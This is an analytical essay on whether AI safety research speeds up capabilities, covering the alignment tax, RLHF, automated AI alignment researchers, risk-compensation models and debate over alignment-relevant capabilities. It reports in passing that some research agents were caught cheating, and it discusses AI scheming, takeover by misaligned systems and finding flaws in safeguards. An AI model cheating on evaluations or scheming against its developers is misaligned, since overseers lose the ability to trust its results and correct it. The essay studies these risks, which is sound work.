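Some alignment researchers think entanglement is an advantage. An alignment tax is the extra money, extra time or lost performance involved in making a system aligned. If a technique makes a system both safer and more capable, the tax is negative, and even a developer with no interest in safety has to adopt the technique to stay competitive. Supporters cite RLHF as an early and imperfect case, because the major AI companies adopted it for commercial reasons and it also made their models less likely to help with dangerous requests.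 They assume that competition will produce more powerful AI anyway, and that companies will therefore use only safety methods that have no net drawback for them.

Critics reply that RLHF bundles two kinds of training. Rewarding helpful answers makes the model more useful, while rewarding refusals makes it less useful to anyone who wants the refused answer, so a developer could keep the profitable training in helpfulness and drop the training in refusal. Another objection is that the average effect on today's products is the wrong thing to measure, because what matters is whether the easiest way to build a very powerful AI is also a safe way. A technique can improve every chatbot on the market without changing that. RLHF may even hide the problem, since it trains models to avoid behaviour that people recognise as bad, and they may still behave badly in ways people don't notice.

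The argument is sound about what companies will adopt, and Ouyang and colleagues gave the same reason for wanting a low tax, but it does not show that adoption reduces the total danger. In the invented example, a technique that adds 10 points of capability and 12 of safety would have a differential gain of 7. It would pass Hendrycks and Mazeika's main test but fail their stricter one, and whether it is desirable for the world depends on how much harm the added capability would cause.

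### AI systems as researchers

By 2026 AI models were doing research themselves, which raised the further question of whether their labour speeds up capabilities research more than safety research. If it does, every improvement in the models widens the gap between the two, whatever human researchers choose to work on.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the most encouraging result for safety. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and obedience to instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying them on small open models and building on one another's results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

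The team measured what share of the distance to a perfect score each method closed. A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, has closed (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or half. They combined the benchmarks for each failure with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. The best methods closed from 26 per cent of the distance for sycophancy to 96 per cent for exploiting flaws in a reward. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The team excluded the 2.4 per cent of runs in which it caught agents cheating.

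For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method for the same benchmarks. On deception, the AI methods closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human methods 20 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. The humans could not test and revise their ideas before submitting them, so the comparison is better evidence of the value of cheap, repeated trials than of who has better ideas. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour, and a human researcher $150.

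This experiment comes close to testing whether safety can be separated from capability, because Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. The results are good evidence that training can reduce these failures without an obvious loss of capability. However, a method that raised capability would have passed, so the experiment does not rule out capability externalities.

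An earlier experiment shows how easily they could arise. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine agents worked on a method for training a model, taking a total of 800 hours and costing about $18,000. Their method closed 97 per cent of the gap between a weak baseline and a model trained on correct answers. A method that does nearly as well without the correct answers would be valuable to anyone who trains models, whatever their purpose.

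Both experiments gave the agents a score to improve, but much safety research has no such score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge which of two safety research proposals is better. It used 92 pairs in which experienced researchers had confident and clearly different opinions of the two proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for another human researcher. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

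The margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points, so even Fable 5's result is only just distinguishable from guessing. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the humans spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the model did little reasoning and could not search the web. More important for the entanglement question, Baig and colleagues did not include proposals for capabilities research, and models may be just as bad at judging those.

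Chen and colleagues gave their agents no capabilities problems either, so the 85 per cent figure for deception does not show that AI labour helps safety research more than capabilities research. A fair comparison would give the same agents equal time and computing power for safety and capabilities problems of similar difficulty. It would include human researchers who could also test and revise their work.

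## Estimates of whether safety research does more good than harm

Whether safety research does more harm than good depends on how much protection it provides, how much time it takes away and what people would have done with that time. Nobody has measured these quantities well, but rough estimates show which matter most.

### The arithmetic of side effects

One such estimate came in reply to Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). Conjecture, an AI safety company, held that speeding up public progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work) is obviously bad if misaligned AGI has more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A commenter answered that the argument needed numbers, and proposed three:

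- A is the number of researchers working on existential safety, as a share of all AI researchers.
- B is how much their work speeds up capabilities, compared with what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly.
- C is how many times worse it is to gain a month of capabilities progress than it is good to gain a month of safety progress.

The harm from side effects, as a share of the benefit, is A × B × C. Suppose A is 10 per cent, B is 10 per cent and C is 10. If the safety researchers spent a month on capabilities, they would add about a tenth of a month of progress. As a side effect of safety work, they add a tenth of that, or 0.01 months. Multiplying by C gives a harm equal to 0.1 months of safety research, which is a tenth of the benefit from the month they produced. If A is 1 per cent, the harm is a hundredth of the benefit.

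Harm and benefit are equal when A × B × C = 1. If A is 10 per cent and C is 10, B must be 100 per cent, which means safety researchers advance capabilities by accident as fast as they could on purpose. The commenter thought many people in AI safety put B at around 100 per cent, and at ten times that for good alignment work. The commenter considered this the most important disagreement.

C is above 1 because earlier AI leaves less time for every kind of preparation, including new laws and better security. If safety research is one of ten equally useful kinds, C is 10. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but describes an argument that would lower C. Slower AI development might also slow alignment research, which partly depends on having powerful models to study and to use as assistants. If half the preparation lost in a month would have had to wait for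 better models anyway, C falls from 10 to 5.

The same commenter used the catch-up argument from the RLHF debate, that faster progress now tends to mean slower progress later. Suppose a discovery removes a year of preparation time now but adds back half a year later. If a year close to the arrival of dangerous AI is twice as useful for preparation as an earlier year, the two effects cancel. The commenter still thought that faster progress was probably harmful on balance by 2023.

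The calculation also treats capabilities research as the only thing that brings advanced AI closer. The commenter put its share below 30 per cent, with the rest coming from sources such as more computing power and experience with products. Using 30 per cent reduces the estimated harm from 10 per cent of the benefit to 3 per cent, and the commenter's best guess was about 1 per cent.

These numbers make net harm look unlikely, but errors in them multiply. If A, B and C are each too low by a factor of three, the uncorrected figure rises from 0.1 to 2.7, and safety research does much more harm than good. The formula is also only valid if a month of safety research produces a month of real safety progress. If the research doesn't reduce the danger, even a small side effect on capabilities makes it harmful on balance, though the main problem then is that the research is useless.

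### Rare ideas with very large effects

B is an average, so estimating it from typical projects can miss a rare idea that changes the whole field. Imagine 1,000 safety projects that each produce 0.1 months of safety progress, or 100 months in total. If 999 of them speed up capabilities by 0.001 months each, and C is 10, they do about 10 months' worth of harm. If the remaining project brings advanced AI forward by a year, total harm rises to about 130 months and outweighs the benefit. Someone examining 50 of the projects at random would have a 95 per cent chance of missing that project.

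This is the most serious objection to the estimate, and there are real candidates for the rare project. One participant in the debate argued that people worried about AGI are unusually able to imagine it and to look for designs more interesting than a larger version of the last model, and cited RLHF as one of their ideas that became widely used. *What just happened?* goes further and attributes to alignment researchers a "major role" in advancing frontier capabilities over the past decade, large enough that outside authors have noticed it too.

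A defender of the low estimate replied that capabilities researchers also have plenty of clever ideas, and that these have mattered less than the willingness to spend money on bigger models. On this account, people concerned about safety sped up AI mainly by recognising this early, especially when OpenAI trained GPT-3. But that was a deliberate attempt to advance capabilities by people who cared about safety, not a side effect of safety research.

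The reply defends the estimate by narrowing what it covers. Ordinary safety projects may have small side effects, while organisations founded or staffed by people worried about AI have had large ones. If so, a funder who wants to avoid repeating GPT-3 should be much more wary of proposals to build stronger models for the sake of safety than of projects that happen to make existing models more reliable.

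Conjecture also feared that small early gains might have large consequences later, because progress is often exponential for a time. Commenters pointed out that exponential growth does not magnify the time gained. If capabilities double every year and an idea doubles them overnight, every later milestone arrives one year sooner. The time gained could grow under other patterns, for example if each advance also shortened the wait for the next, but that would require a separate argument.

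### Whether researchers should avoid all side effects

One response to the uncertainty is to allow only safety research that does not advance capabilities. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that alignment researchers would never get anything done if they had to prove their work met this standard, just as renewable energy researchers would get nothing done if they could not emit any carbon. He thought the distinction between alignment and capabilities was useful to individuals choosing a project, but too disputed to organise a whole society around. An opponent in the same discussion preferred decades of theoretical work, with no training of large models until most researchers agreed on a safe design. Ngo compared that to asking medieval theologians to find the correct theory of physics without experiments.

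The comparison with renewables is a fair argument against requiring that safety research never advance capabilities, but it is less reassuring about the size of the side effects. An engineer can estimate the carbon emitted in making a solar panel and compare it with the carbon the panel will save. Alignment researchers have no comparable estimates for their work, and an idea, unlike a tonne of carbon, can spread freely to every AI company.

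Supporters of a strict rule say it guards against self-deception, because researchers stand to gain money and prestige from more capable models and will tend to approve their own projects if they may weigh safety against capabilities case by case. The defender of the low estimate answered that a project adding ten units of safety and one of capability is better than a project adding one unit of safety and no capability. If each unit of capability does as much harm as X units of safety do good, the first project is worth 10 − X and the second is worth 1, so the first is better whenever X is below 9. The defender also guessed that ruling out 30 per cent of safety topics would lose at least two to four times as much value as cutting all safety work by 30 per cent. At the top of that range the loss exceeds the field's entire output, so the guess cannot be literally right, but it is plausible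 that the forbidden topics would include some of the best.

### Safety work that speeds up deployment

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, argues that advances in safety and alignment "almost always shorten AI timelines". Whenever companies get better at making a system do what they want, they use the improvement to release products sooner and to build better tools for their own programmers. An obedient model will help a user who asks it to write code for an unsafe AGI, and a truthful one will answer that user's technical questions. Safety research can therefore shorten timelines without making a model more capable, by removing a reason not to use it.

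Critch advises researchers to work out who will use their results and for what, because the safety of any technical advance depends on who receives it, but does not conclude that people should stop doing safety research. Nor does Critch conclude that reaching AGI sooner is always worse. If AGI came late, it might arrive in a world with a huge surplus of computing power and grow dangerous very suddenly, so an earlier arrival could be safer in some circumstances.

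According to a reply from the other side of the debate, safety does make AI easier to sell, but this effect is very small compared with that of direct work on capabilities. On this view, the worry also proves too much, because even talking about the dangers of AI attracts attention and investment. Critch's mechanism is hard to dispute, but "almost always" describes how often it operates, not how strongly, and its strength should be counted in B.

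### Risk compensation

Even if safety research neither adds capability nor speeds up deployment, developers may respond to it by taking more risk. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had largely offset the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Many later studies of other activities found little or no such effect, although the evidence for it in NASCAR racing is apparently strong.

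Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, built a simple model of how this could happen with AI. Outsiders first do an amount of safety work, S. One developer then chooses how capable to make its AI and how widely to deploy it. The variable x represents both choices, measured by the benefit to the developer if all goes well. The chance that the world survives is e^(−x/S), which falls as x increases and rises as S increases. The developer values a catastrophe at zero, a world without the AI at k, and a world with safe AI at x + k.

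The developer therefore maximises (x + k)e^(−x/S). The best choice is x = S − k, or no AI at all if S is below k. The table shows this for a developer that considers life without AI no better than a catastrophe (k = 0) and for one that considers it better (k = 1). In the last column, the second developer gains nothing from raising x above 3.

| Safety work, S | Survival if k = 0 | Survival if k = 1 | Survival if k = 1 and x cannot exceed 3 |
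|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 37% | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 37% | 47% | 47% |
| 8 | 37% | 42% | 69% |
| 30 | 37% | 38% | 90% |

With k = 0, the developer doubles x whenever safety work doubles, and total risk stays the same. With k = 1, safety work increases total risk. When the technology is very dangerous, the developer doesn't use it and everyone survives, but the developer uses more of it as it becomes safer. The developer judges that it gains from this because the benefit of a more powerful AI outweighs the added risk, but people who share the risk and receive little of the benefit do not gain.

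The last column resembles the history of aviation. If aeroplanes had stayed as dangerous as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anybody would have flown and there would have been fewer crashes. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work greatly reduced crashes per flight, because airlines had little to gain from flying recklessly. In the table, safety work starts to help once the developer has all the capability it wants.

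Risk compensation therefore matters for AI only if fear of disaster is holding developers back. A commenter on the model doubted that it is or ever will be. If companies build as fast as they can whatever the danger, safety work can't make them less cautious, so it helps. Trammell agreed that there was little restraint in 2024, but expected more if AI came to offer both enormous benefits and large risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of technology races between states published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, similarly finds that when rivals are holding back the riskiest technologies, risk compensation weakens or reverses the effect of making those technologies safer. Both results are theoretical, and neither shows how large the effect is for AI.

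In the model, measuring danger can also be better than reducing it. Suppose S is 2 and k is 1, but the developer believes twice as much safety work exists as really does. It will choose x = 3 instead of 1, and the chance of survival will fall from 61 to 22 per cent. An accurate evaluation of the risk would bring the chance back to 61 per cent without making the technology any safer. The commenter thought much technical safety research already works partly this way, by giving developers a common picture of the danger. Trammell also recommends work that makes systems already close to release safer but does less for more powerful ones that developers are holding back out of fear.

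### The dispute over alignment-relevant capabilities

In 2026 some safety researchers proposed advancing certain capabilities on purpose. They argued that somebody should improve alignment-relevant capabilities now that AI systems do research. These are skills, such as philosophical or conceptual reasoning, that may help AI with alignment research more than with other AI research.

Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny expect that people will eventually have to hand most safety work and strategy to AI systems. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published in February, they argue that these systems should be only slightly more capable than the task requires, because more capable systems are more likely to scheme, which means pretending to share their developers' aims while pursuing their own. Companies have commercial reasons to make AI good at programming and AI research,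 but may neglect its judgement on questions where nobody can check the answer. If that judgement lags, the handover must wait for a generally more capable and more dangerous system. Greenblatt and Stastny admit that some general acceleration may be unavoidable, and they would much prefer to gain more time.

In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, Wei Dai suggests that AI systems with better strategic judgement might recognise that it is too dangerous for AI to keep building more powerful AI, and help people arrange a pause. Dai considers this easier than making AI good at philosophy, because the target is clearer. It also has an advantage over hoping that AI systems will refuse to do capabilities research, since companies could train them not to refuse. But Dai warns that better strategic judgement would make it easier for misaligned systems to take over.

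Work on these skills has begun. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three benchmarks for the kind of argument used in philosophy and in forecasting the future of AI, where practical experiments offer little feedback.

A critic set out the case against in a forum post later in 2026, and a researcher who builds training data for philosophy replied in the comments. The critic mainly argued that alignment and capabilities research share the same bottlenecks. AI systems judge evidence poorly, handle messy concepts badly and are unreliable when there is no correct answer to check against. Fixing any of these problems would probably speed up both kinds of research. Bostrom feared a similar coupling between brain emulation and neuromorphic AI.

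The researcher replied that companies already work so hard on general research skills that outsiders can add little, and that they have a better way to train them than philosophy. In mathematics or programming, a company can generate a billion attempts at a problem, check them automatically and reward the one that contains a clever new idea. Nobody can pick out the one good attempt in moral philosophy this way, so philosophical training would be a poor way to improve AI research. The reply is persuasive about moral philosophy but less so about judging which research directions are promising, which is also hard to check and matters to both fields.

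Techniques may also spread beyond their intended use. Adding "let's think step by step" to a question, which seemed a modest way to get more careful answers, worked across many subjects and helped inspire models trained to reason at length. A method for getting models to do good philosophy might likewise show companies how to draw out other skills. The researcher called such cases exceptions, and said that capabilities researchers usually find that training on one subject does not carry over far to others. Someone could also supply only data, such as recordings of philosophers' discussions, without developing new techniques. Teaching a model Ainu, a language with very few remaining speakers, would let it debate ethics in Ainu without making it better at ethics.

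That answers another of the critic's complaints, that supporters cannot consistently believe that these skills are easy to improve, that they overlap with general capabilities, and that companies have already found every easy improvement in general capabilities. The beliefs are compatible if the easy gains lie in the part that doesn't overlap. But the researcher conceded that skills that would help an AI take over, such as finding flaws in its safeguards, may also lie far from what companies train for, so outsiders could accidentally advance them considerably.

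The critic also worried that the earlier arrival of advanced AI would hurt plans that need time more than labour, such as campaigning for a pause or developing ways to verify an international agreement on computing power. Better AI assistants might make up for some of the lost time in research, but they would not get a bill through Congress much faster. The researcher answered that every alignment project has drawbacks, including the critic's preferred ones, so identifying a drawback is not enough without weighing it against the benefit. That is the right standard, but applying it requires knowing how much training in philosophy improves AI research, and neither of them had measured that.

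Finally, the critic argued that an AI system doing alignment research has to be both skilled and trustworthy. In the critic's view, general progress will probably bring the skill anyway but may not make models trustworthy, because current ones still flatter users and depart from their developers' rules. The researcher replied that today's models are aligned enough for extra skill to be useful, and that Claude Opus 5.5 helps with alignment experiments much more than Opus 4.1 did. That reply holds only while models stay about as well aligned as they are now. Greenblatt and Stastny mostly assume in their proposal that others have dealt with scheming separately. Without that assumption, Dai's warning applies to conceptual skill as well as to strategy.
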